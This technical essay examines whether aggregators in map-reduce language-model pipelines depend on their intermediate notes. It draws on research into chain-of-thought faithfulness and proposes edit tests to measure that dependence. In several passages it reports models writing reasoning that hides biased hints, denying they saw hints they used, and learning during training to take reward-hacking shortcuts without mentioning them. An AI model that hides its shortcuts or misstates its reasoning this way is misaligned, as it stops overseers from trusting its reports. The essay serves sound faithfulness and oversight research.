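Suppose the engineer asks whether the plant has had any valve failure. Notes 1, 3 and 6 each establish that it has, so the answer stays "yes" if the engineer deletes any one of them. After testing all six notes this way, the engineer would find that no single deletion changed the answer, and might conclude that the aggregator ignores all the notes. Deleting notes 1, 3 and 6 together should change the answer to "no".

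Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens with document pages. They gave four models six-page inputs in which the fact needed for the answer appeared more than once, such as a chart value that the text repeats. They then covered either the evidence location listed in a benchmark or every copy of the fact they had found. When they covered only the listed location, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every copy. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when they covered the listed location but became incorrect when they covered every copy.

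Each percentage comes from only 25 to 32 questions, and the researchers chose inputs that contained copies. But copies aren't rare in long documents. In a sample from the long-document benchmark MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the questions had a copy outside the listed evidence, as did 14 of 26 for financial reports. Map-reduce can add more copies when neighboring chunks overlap, because two map calls may report the same sentence.

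Yuan and colleagues distinguish between whether a particular place that states a fact is necessary and whether the answer depends on that fact. Deleting one note tests whether that note is necessary, while testing dependence on the fact requires deleting every note that states it. Neither test identifies which copy of the fact the model used.

Finding all the copies is difficult. A search for matching numbers or phrases found 88% of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the pages it selected had one. Having a model verify each candidate was more selective, but found only 55% of the pages with copies after a reviewer's corrections. Still, covering the verified copies closed 78% of the gap between covering one place and covering them all. The search may be easier in a map-reduce pipeline because notes are shorter than pages.

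### How many aggregator calls 200 chunks need

With six notes, an engineer could run the aggregator on every possible subset, which takes 64 calls. The results would allow a calculation of Shapley values, which credit each note with its average effect over every order in which the notes could be added. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies this method to retrieved documents and warns that it is feasible only for small numbers of them. The table shows why, using five runs per condition except in the last row, which has one:

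| Test on 200 notes | Aggregator calls |
|---|---|
| Edit 20 randomly chosen notes, one at a time | 105 |
| Edit every note, one at a time | 1,005 |
| Delete every possible pair | 99,505 |
| Run every subset once | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The first three rows include five runs on the unedited notes. If each note has 100 tokens, each call reads about 20,000 tokens of notes, and editing every note in turn requires reading about 20 million tokens. The original pipeline needed only 201 calls.

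The sample of 20 is a sensible start for most purposes. If the answer follows all 20 edits, the engineer can be 95% confident that it would follow at least about 86% of such edits across the whole set. But the sample can easily miss one badly handled note, so the full 1,005 calls may be worth making for a count of safety failures.

Deleting random groups of notes and fitting a simple model to the results takes less computation to estimate each note's influence. Yuan and colleagues tried this with ContextCite, a published tool, using 128 random deletions per input. When a fact had copies, the listed passage scored only about a third as high as a comparable passage without copies, because the score was split among the copies. A low score can therefore mean that other notes contain the same fact.

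### Agreement before and after an edit

Somov and colleagues ran edits with known consequences on 12 open-weight models, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule, C, turns an intermediate structure into an answer:

| Task (examples) | Input | Intermediate structure | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (1,233) | A student's chemistry answer | True/false grading checklist | Flip checklist items |
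| AVeriTeC (178) | A claim and explanations of the evidence | Yes/no answers to subquestions | Flip the answers |
| TabFact (1,252) | A statement and a table | A query that checks the statement | Change a column or operator |
| CRUXEval (788) | A short Python function and its input | The variables' values at each line | Change a value |

In RiceChem, for example, C computes the grade by counting the items marked true. Each model first wrote a structure and an answer. The researchers then edited the structure, put it at the start of the model's own reply, and had the model write only the final answer.

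One CRUXEval example uses a function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. With an input of 3, the correct trace has y = 4 and the function returns 8. The researchers changed the trace to y = 7, so a model that follows the trace should output 14.

They scored the models with two formulas:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ and C(mᵢ\*) = ŷᵢ\*]

Here m̂ᵢ is the structure that the model wrote for example i, and ŷᵢ is its answer. The edited structure is mᵢ\*, and ŷᵢ\* is the answer after the edit. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of examples. F_ID is the share of examples in which the model's original answer agrees with its structure. F_Strong also requires the new answer to follow the edit. The gap, Δ = F_ID − F_Strong, is the share of examples in which the original answer agreed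 with the structure but the new answer didn't follow the edit. On the six original notes and the edit to note 6, the always-3 aggregator would score 1 on F_ID and 0 on F_Strong.

These are the averages over all 12 models:

| Task | Agreed before the edit (F_ID) | Followed the edit | Both (F_Strong) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
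| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

For AVeriTeC, the paper's text gives slightly higher averages, 0.72 and 0.49, which match the results without the largest model, Qwen3-235B. With either set of averages, agreement falls by about a third when the answer must also follow an edit. TabFact's gap is small because the models' answers rarely agreed with their own queries even before the edit, so the small gap isn't a sign of strong dependence.

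Qwen3-235B had the largest drop, from 0.74 to 0.16 on CRUXEval. In cases where its answer had agreed with its own trace, it followed the edit only about 22% of the time. It was also the most accurate model on this task, and Somov and colleagues conclude that strong coding models calculate the result directly from the function. In the example above, such a model would output 8, which is what the function returns, but the test counts this as a failure because the model didn't use the trace. Large models dropped much less on RiceChem (0.70 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 70B), probably because a grade is hard to work out without the checklist.

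Some failures may reflect formatting more than dependence. AVeriTeC has only two verdicts, so random guessing should be right about half the time, but Qwen3-235B's accuracy was 0.40 with the standard prompt and 0.00 with the most forceful one. Most likely, the scoring program couldn't find a verdict in many of the model's replies. Edit tests should count unreadable answers separately.

### Corrections and corruptions

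The researchers corrected the model's structure when it was wrong and put an error in it when it was right. Most models followed the inserted errors more often than the corrections. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC.

Somov and colleagues suggest that an edit disturbs a right answer more easily than it fixes a wrong one, but their experiment doesn't establish the cause. Selection may explain part of the difference, because corrections happen only on examples the model failed, which are likely to be harder. The model can also still see the input it misread. If it gave a student too much credit when it filled in the checklist, it may do so again when it writes the grade.

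In one of the paper's examples, the final step went wrong even before an edit. A model marked four checklist items true but gave a grade of 6. The paper treats this checklist as supporting a 6, although under its stated rule four true items give a 4. After the researchers corrected the checklist to two true items, the model gave the right grade, 2.

Text messages between agents produced the opposite pattern. In Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, agents first answered each question independently. The researchers saved those answers, then gave one agent another's message and let it revise. With Qwen3-4B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the results were:

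| Message | Wrong answers corrected by a right peer | Right answers spoiled by a wrong peer |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a chance to revise | 7% | 2% |
| Peer's answer | 39% | 20% |
| Peer's full reasoning and answer | 80% | 58% |

Full reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled on all four of the paper's benchmarks, though only narrowly on GSM8K. True reasoning may be easier to defend than false reasoning when the receiver can check it against the question. A checklist with one altered item gives the receiver no argument to check, and a bare "No defects found" is similar. A note with supporting evidence is closer to Li and colleagues' full messages.

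The table also shows why an edit test should vary how much detail the notes contain. When the message included reasoning, the same receiver with the same instructions was about twice as likely to accept a correction and nearly three times as likely to accept an error.

### A tool, stronger prompts and training

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make models follow their intermediate structures. One was to have the model pass its structure to a program that applied C. With eight models, this reduced the gap below 0.03 in most cases. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, Gemma-2 2B at 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B at 0.18, which had trouble writing the checklist in the form the program needed.

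The paper concludes that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation. That is plausible for a small model counting checklist items, but less so for AVeriTeC, where the rule combines at most seven yes/no answers. The program also stops the model from writing its own answer, so it removes calculation errors and bypass routes together. The smaller gap therefore can't show which mattered more. The baseline figures are also uncertain, because the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's original gap on AVeriTeC as 0.63 in one place and 0.41 in another.

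With the tool, models followed the structure more closely, but their average accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact, from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval, and barely changed on RiceChem. When the structures are often wrong, a model that ignores them can be more accurate.

The researchers also tried telling models that someone might have altered the structure and that it should take priority over the input. The strongest prompt called it "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". Finally, they trained two models with direct preference optimization, a method that uses pairs of responses. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edited structure and the other kept the old answer. The table gives F_Strong for those two models:

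| Model and task | Standard prompt | Strongest prompt | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, RiceChem | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-3 8B, TabFact | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 8B, CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RiceChem | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TabFact | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
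| Llama 3.1 8B, CRUXEval | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Somov and colleagues describe the benefit of stronger prompts as limited and inconsistent, which fits these two models, but their full results are more encouraging for larger ones. On AVeriTeC, the strongest prompt raised F_Strong from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama 3.1 70B. An explicit instruction is probably worth trying with a capable aggregator.

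Preference training helped Qwen-3 8B on three tasks. On AVeriTeC, it raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and agreement from 0.72 to 0.93, but F_Strong didn't improve. An engineer who checked only accuracy and agreement would have thought the training had worked. Llama's gain on CRUXEval is uncertain because the score varied by about 0.14 between training runs.

### Edits that an agent can undo

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, edited the reasoning of an agent built on GPT-4o. Another model rewrote the agent's first reasoning step to contradict the original, and the agent then continued from there to a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the similarity of the old and new answers, S, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is

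φ = 1 − S(a, a\*),

where a is the original answer and a\* the new one. Khanzadeh counted a violation when the answers were very similar despite a substantial edit.

| Category | Mean φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.06 | 92% |
| Science | 0.03 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.33 | 20% |

In one case, a step was edited to deny that humans cause global warming, but the agent still reached almost the same answer (S = 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that the model relied on its prior knowledge and that the reasoning was not essential to the answer.

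That conclusion is too strong, because the agent wrote new steps after the edit. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in those later steps and returned to its original view. The final answer could therefore have depended entirely on the later steps. Editing a chunk output avoids this problem, since the other notes stay fixed and only the aggregator runs again. The test also has no exact target answer, and the sample is unclear, because the paper describes 500 queries but its overall violation rate of 76.7% comes from 30 traces.

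The difference between subjects is still informative, because a model can often recall the answers to general knowledge and science questions but usually has to work out a calculation. Similarly, an edit is less likely to change an aggregator's output when the aggregator has memorized the source.

### When the source is hidden

Somov and colleagues' models could still see the input after the edit, so they resemble a re-grounded aggregator more than a strict one. A model with the Python function in its prompt can check the incorrect y = 7 against the code. A strict aggregator that receives an edited note 6 has no report to compare it with, so these results probably overstate how often it would ignore an edit.

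*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that this matters. In the study, models exchanged KV caches, the internal records a model builds as it processes text. In one test, the sender's prompt contained four made-up pairs of words, and the receiver's contained only a question about them with four possible answers. Qwen3-8B answered all the questions correctly with the right cache and 23% to 25% correctly with a cache of irrelevant pairs, which is about chance.

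With a cache from another question, accuracy fell to about 11%. In nearly two thirds of these cases, the receiver gave the correct answer to the other question. This is strong evidence of dependence because the answers changed in a predictable way.

The results were very different when the receiver could solve the problem alone. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% whether it received the right cache or another problem's. On MedQA, using another question's cache lowered its score by only 0.4 points, but replacing the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7. Blanking the message alone would have made its content seem very important, which is a good reason to include a swap in any test that uses deletion.

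KV caches aren't text, and looking up one of four word pairs is much simpler than combining 200 notes. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) used a setup closer to a map-reduce pipeline in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*. They split a passage among several agents, which wrote arguments about a multiple-choice question. A second layer of agents refined the arguments, and an aggregator chose the answer without seeing the passage.

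The aggregator was right 92.8% of the time with honest agents and 37.9% of the time with only the question. The researchers then had one of the three second-layer agents argue for a wrong answer and against the right one. Accuracy fell to 44.3%, and the aggregator chose that wrong answer on half of the questions. Deleting the misleading output raised accuracy by 45 points, even though this also removed that agent's part of the passage.

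This aggregator clearly used the text it received, but it may not have used it well. The two honest outputs still supported the right answer, so an ideal aggregator might have rejected the third. Unlike a map call, the honest agents also knew the correct answer before they wrote their arguments. The models are also old by current standards.

### The missing experiment

No known study edits the chunk outputs of a true map-reduce pipeline and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Ou and Lapata replaced intermediate summaries with source passages in such a pipeline, but they did so to improve the final summary. DeYoung and colleagues' test with film reviews comes close, but people, not a model, had written the reviews.

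The experiment would be fairly easy to run. It needs questions whose answers a program can calculate from accurate notes, such as counts, earliest dates, and whether any report meets a criterion. Using newly written documents would ensure that the aggregator had not memorized the source, and a second set based on famous texts would show how much memorization matters. Map calls would write the notes once, and every experimental condition would reuse them.

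Each set of notes would then go to the aggregator in five versions: unedited, corrupted, reworded, with every copy of a fact removed, and swapped for another set. Where a map call had made a mistake, a corrected version would replace the corrupted one. Running all five with and without the source in the prompt would measure the effect of re-grounding. With 100 document sets and five runs per version in each condition, the test would take 5,000 aggregator calls. Repeating it with 6, 50 and 200 notes would show whether dependence weakens as the input grows.

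Experimenters should record whether the answer changed to the target, changed to something else, or stayed the same. An unchanged answer suggests that the aggregator ignored the note or got the information by another route, while a change to the wrong answer suggests that it used the note but combined it badly. A single accuracy score would not distinguish these two failures, which need different fixes.

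Ordinary summaries are harder to test because no program can calculate the right one. A researcher could still plant a distinctive fact in one note, such as a valve failure with an unusual cause, and check whether the summary includes it. A good summary can leave out minor facts, so the planted fact has to be important enough that any competent summary would mention it.

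## How the problem compares with unfaithful chain of thought

Since 2023, researchers have run versions of the edit test on "chain of thought", the reasoning a single model writes before it answers, though the test may be new to map-reduce pipelines. For example, a model asked how many reports record a valve failure might go through them one by one and then give the total. Writing out the steps often makes the answer more accurate, and people naturally read the steps as an explanation of the answer.

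A chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer. When one call writes both the reasoning and the answer, whatever the model computed while reading the question is still available when it writes the answer. The model can settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it.

### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added a bias to the prompt and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks. In one version, the user suggested a randomly chosen answer. In the other, the correct option in every worked example was (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, almost entirely because the models switched to the answer the bias favored. Only one of the 426 explanations of biased answers that the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

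The models also changed their arguments to fit the biased answer. One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Claude 1.0 normally explained that Rooney plays soccer and that players shoot from outside the 18-yard box. With the (A) bias, it wrote that "eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football and answered that the sentence was implausible.

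Another of their experiments resembles swapping chunk outputs. GPT-3.5 read a story about a Black man and a White woman and had to say who was trying to buy drugs. In one version, the man asked about prices and the woman fidgeted with her pockets; in the other, they switched behaviors. In the paper's example, the model chose the man both times and cited whichever behavior the story gave him. Each explanation might seem plausible on its own, but together they show that the cited evidence didn't determine the answer.

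Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the prompt alone and altered the reasoning. They used a 175-billion-parameter model, eight sets of multiple-choice questions and four tests:

- They cut the reasoning off partway and asked for the answer.
- They put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had a model reword the start of the reasoning without seeing the question, then let the original model continue.
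- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, so the reasoning ended with 4.67% and the model gave that as its answer. The answer clearly followed the reasoning here, but results varied widely between tasks. The first two scores below run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the answer changed more often.

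| Task | Reasoning cut off | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied most on its reasoning for questions it answered poorly without it. It could already answer easy science questions without reasoning, so damaging the reasoning made little difference. On the logic questions, the reasoning often affected the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, and using dots in its place didn't improve accuracy.

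Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Larger models can answer more questions unaided, so they may need the written steps less.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2025, Anthropic applied the biased-prompt test to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The prompts contained hints about the answer, some right and some wrong. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another put it in fake metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For a group of hints that included one about unauthorized access to the system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

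The questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning, which Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation. Harder tasks might make the models write out more of their real reasoning. The rates also depend on how the researchers judge whether a passage mentions the hint, and both models are old by current standards. Models sometimes deny seeing a hint rather than just omitting it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question while demonstrably using one.

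Reasoning that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the answer may still depend on it. For example, a hint could lead a model to consider one option, and the written argument could then lead it to choose that option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes reasoning that fails the hint test and replaces all of it with three dots. If the answer changes, the paper counts the reasoning as faithful by this second measure.

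### Which written steps matter

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. They counted a sentence as necessary if removing it changed the answer, and as sufficient if the model gave its original answer from that sentence alone. The table shows results for five of the models on film-review sentiment and GSM8K math problems.

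| Model | Sentiment: necessary | Sentiment: sufficient | Math: necessary | Math: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

The evidence does not fully support either of Basu and Chakraborty's conclusions, that most models' reasoning is decorative and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes it genuine. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the math problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, so its reasoning as a whole was essential even though single sentences almost never were. Its sentences may repeat each other's content, just as three notes can each record that the plant has had a valve failure.

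The o4-mini figures look suspicious for a different reason. A review is either positive or negative, so even a model that guessed would repeat its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini's sufficiency is only 1.6%. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program found no usable answer in most replies and counted them as changed answers.

Their experiment with invented reviews is more useful for designing tests. For three of the models, 3% to 18% of the sentences were necessary when a review contained one clear cue, and 28% to 35% were necessary when it contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. A test of an aggregator will likewise be more sensitive if each note contains something that the others don't.

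*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, September 2026) looked inside two small Qwen3 models that were given chains of two to six made-up facts to follow. The facts linked nonsense words, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The models wrote down each link before giving the answer.

For each written step, the researchers prepared a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the step named a different word. They copied the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) from that step into the original run. If the model was using the written step, its final answer should change to the one the different word implied.

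With Qwen3-4B, this happened for 76.9% of steps, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were copied to a random position. Editing the text of the step produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B used only 54.8% of its steps by the internal measure, falling from 68.4% on two-link chains to 29.7% on six-link chains.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the gap between the two methods as evidence that text editing overstates faithfulness. They may be right, but their internal method probably also misses some dependence, since even when they used it on the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. Their larger model used its steps more than the smaller one did, the reverse of what Lanham and colleagues found. The tasks may explain this, since a model can't answer a question about nonsense words without looking up the links.

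Agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer is also weak evidence of faithfulness when measured in the model's internal features. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the features active in five models when they answered directly and when they reasoned first. High overlap made a strong causal effect only 8% more likely. Correct answers don't show that the reasoning was faithful either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared what models' steps depended on with what those steps logically required, and found only a weak or inconsistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers.

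### Matching the tests

Each test of written reasoning has a counterpart for chunk outputs. The examples use the six original notes.

| Test of written reasoning | Counterpart for the notes |
|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning off | Give the aggregator only notes 1 to 3, which record two failures |
| Insert a mistake | Change note 6 to "No defects found" |
| Reword the reasoning | Reword note 1 without changing its meaning |
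| Replace the reasoning with dots | Replace the notes with filler of the same length |
| Add a hint to the prompt | Tell the aggregator, "I think there were five failures" |

The effect of removing notes is easier to interpret than that of removing reasoning steps. Steps in a chain build on each other, and Lanham and colleagues note that the last steps almost always state the answer, so cutting them off may remove only a conclusion that the model would have copied. The six notes have no fixed order, none of them contains the total, and a tester can work out the count that any subset implies.

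Edited notes have a similar advantage over an edited chain of thought, because the model in Lanham and colleagues' study wrote new steps after the inserted mistake and could correct it, as the agent in *Project Ariadne* did.

Rewording tests whether the answer depends on the meaning of the text or on its exact form. In written reasoning, models might hide useful information in their choice of words. An aggregator could likewise respond to the order or style of the notes, or recognize a memorized document from a distinctive phrase. If accuracy drops after a careful rewording, the notes carried something that a human reader wouldn't see.

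The most important difference is in the hint test. A model that reasons in a single call sees the hint before it writes its reasoning and can argue for the hinted answer, as Claude did about Rooney. In a map-reduce pipeline, the notes already exist when the aggregator reads the leading question. If the aggregator answers 5, the engineer can count three failures in the notes and see that something is wrong.

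This protection disappears if the map calls receive the same leading question, and they usually receive the user's question. The map call on report 5 might then describe a leaking pump seal as a valve problem, which would make the answer 5 look justified. A good test would put the suggestion in the aggregator's prompt alone, then in every prompt, and compare both results with those from a neutral question. Developers can also remove the user's opinion from the question before the map calls run.

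### What separate calls prevent

Suppose that while reading report 6, a model works out that the failed valve is the one report 4 describes as sound. A single call reading all six reports can use this in its answer without writing it down. But a strict aggregator has no access to a map call's internal computation, so anything the map call works out but omits from its note is lost.

An unwritten step in a chain of thought can leave the answer correct but the explanation incomplete, whereas in a strict pipeline it can make the answer wrong. This is one way to understand the decomposition tax. The aggregator can still bypass the notes by drawing on its memory or the wording of the question.

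Separate calls also make text edits more conclusive. The aggregator receives only a text note from each map call, so the call can't influence it through a hidden path that an edit to the note would miss. The aggregator's own internal processing is still as hard to observe as any other model's.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, were early to test whether separate contexts help. They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three methods:

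- ordinary chain of thought
- one call that breaks the question into subquestions, answers them, and then gives a final answer
- separate calls for the subquestions, followed by a final call that sees the original question and the list of subanswers

One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The subanswers were 1996 and 2004, and the final call returned yes.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
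|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to missing steps (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate calls did best on all three measures of faithfulness but were 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. Answers changed 24 points more often than with chain of thought after an inserted mistake, but 19 of those points came from using subquestions within one call. Separate contexts mattered much more for missing steps and for the user's suggestion. Subquestions in one call made the model more susceptible to the suggestion.

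Even here, the methods differed in more than their contexts. The one-call method presented the subanswers as the model's own earlier writing, while the separate-call method put them in the user's message. Models may rely more on text that a user supplies, whoever wrote it.

The 33.6% figure is also not a dependence rate, because the test counted any change of answer and had no target answer. It therefore can't distinguish an ignored mistake from one that didn't matter. For example, changing The Shins' date from 1996 to 1998 would leave the right answer as yes. The final model might also have learned when both bands formed in training, and the subquestion calls had no documents to read. The system therefore resembles a strict pipeline more in its structure than in its task.

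Later work supports parts of this picture but doesn't repeat the whole test. Liu and colleagues list question decomposition among the ways to make reasoning more faithful, although they propose fine-tuning. Bu and colleagues found that strict separation caused much larger accuracy losses on newer models, but they didn't measure whether answers followed edits. The accuracy loss is therefore well established for some tasks, but the evidence here for the faithfulness benefit comes from one model from 2023.

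### When the aggregator also reasons

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and an aggregator can too. The reduce step then has two parts:

T = a(q, M₁, …, Mₙ)

Y = b(q, M₁, …, Mₙ, T)

Here T is the aggregator's written reasoning, a is the process that produces it, and b is the process that produces the answer. The notes can affect the answer through T or directly. An auditor can read both the notes and T, but either could fail to show how the answer was produced.

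With a leading question, for example, the aggregator could write that notes 1, 3 and 6 record failures and that the corroded flange in note 2 and the leaking seal in note 5 should also count, and then answer 5. The reasoning cites the notes and agrees with the answer, but the user's suggestion may have been the real cause. Notes 2 and 5 both say the valves were fine, but someone who read only T, without checking the notes, could easily accept the reasoning.

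Two edits help separate the possibilities. First, the engineer changes a note and lets the aggregator write new reasoning, which tests whether the answer depends on the note, either directly or through the reasoning. Then the engineer restores the note, changes the count in the reasoning, and asks for the answer again. If the answer follows the edited note but not the edited reasoning, the engineer should trust the notes more than the aggregator's account of them.

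Asking the aggregator to explain how it used the notes may not help much, and a longer explanation isn't evidence that it used them. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary. The model wrote more steps, but only 15.4% of them were necessary, compared with 14.1% under the ordinary prompt. They tested this on only 100 film reviews, so the result doesn't rule out better prompts for other tasks.

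The same caution applies to a map call's explanations. In Zhou and colleagues' format, each chunk output includes a rationale for its answer. The aggregator may depend completely on that rationale, even if it is a post hoc justification of the map call's answer.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training can change what models write about their own behavior. Google examined an existing training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, and measured how often the model mentioned the shortcuts it took to score well without doing the task properly (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

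Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. However, the run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

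Models rewarded for their answers can also learn shortcuts that they don't mention in their reasoning. Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Training Claude on hard math and coding problems initially made its reasoning more faithful, but faithfulness leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

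A penalty on one text can also change another text that the grader never reads. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* trained models in simple artificial settings and penalized them for mentioning a form of cheating in their final output. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

Based on these results, grading chunk outputs could make them less informative. This is an inference, since none of the experiments trained a map-reduce pipeline. Suppose the inspector in report 4 found no defects but couldn't test one valve because a gauge was broken. A grader that marks notes down for uncertainty would favor "No defects found" over a note that also mentions the untested valve. The shorter note is accurate and the count of recorded failures is still 3, but the engineer wouldn't know that a valve went untested.

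A grader that checks only source accuracy could have a similar effect. Every extra detail is a chance to make a mistake, so training would favor notes with fewer details. Adding a reward for completeness would help if the grader can recognize which details matter, but that can be hard to do from a single chunk, as with the batch number in report 2.

The effect may well be weaker than in Google's run, where taking shortcuts presumably still improved the model's score, so the training rewarded doing it silently. Concealing a valve failure usually doesn't improve a map call's score. If the training also rewards correct final answers, leaving out facts that a strict aggregator needs from the notes lowers the reward. But this protects only the facts that affect the training questions, not a warning that matters only to the human reader. Rewarding final answers could also favor notes that another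 model can interpret but a person can't, the kind of hidden encoding that Lanham and colleagues looked for with their rewording test.

A developer can check for this by running the map calls on the same reports before and after training. The notes should still contain the answers to questions that the training never used, including questions about doubts and untested equipment, and rewording the notes shouldn't reduce the aggregator's accuracy. Grading puts no pressure on the notes if a developer only reads the grades, but rerunning a map call until its note passes does put pressure on them, even without training, because the pipeline then keeps only the kind of note that passes.

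## Pipeline designs that tie the answer to the intermediate outputs

Edit tests can show after the fact whether an aggregator used its notes. A developer can also restrict in advance what the aggregator is able to do with them. These five designs run from the tightest link between notes and answer to the loosest:

| Aggregator | What the design guarantees | Suited to | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
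| A program that counts, filters or joins | The answer follows from the recorded fields by a known rule | Counts, dates, matching records | Passes on wrong or missing fields |
| A model that picks one chunk output | The answer is a copy of one chunk output | Questions that one chunk can answer | Picks the wrong output, or needs several |
| A model that cites a chunk output for each claim | Each claim names a place to check | Reports and summaries | Cites a note that played no part in the claim |
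| A model that writes freely | The aggregator can't read the source | Rough summaries | Drops, invents or remembers content |
| A model that writes freely and sees the source | Nothing about the chunk outputs | Hard questions where accuracy matters most | Answers from the source and ignores the notes |

The designs are ordered by how much the answer depends on the intermediate outputs, not by accuracy. An aggregator near the bottom of the order can be right more often than a program, and the map calls can write a false note in any design.

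### Counting with a program

A program can't reliably count failures described in prose, so each map call has to fill in fixed fields. The record for report 6 might give the valve as "inlet" and the failure field as "yes", with a sentence from the report as evidence. If vᵢ is 1 when record i has "yes" in the failure field and 0 otherwise, the program computes

Y = v₁ + v₂ + … + v₆.

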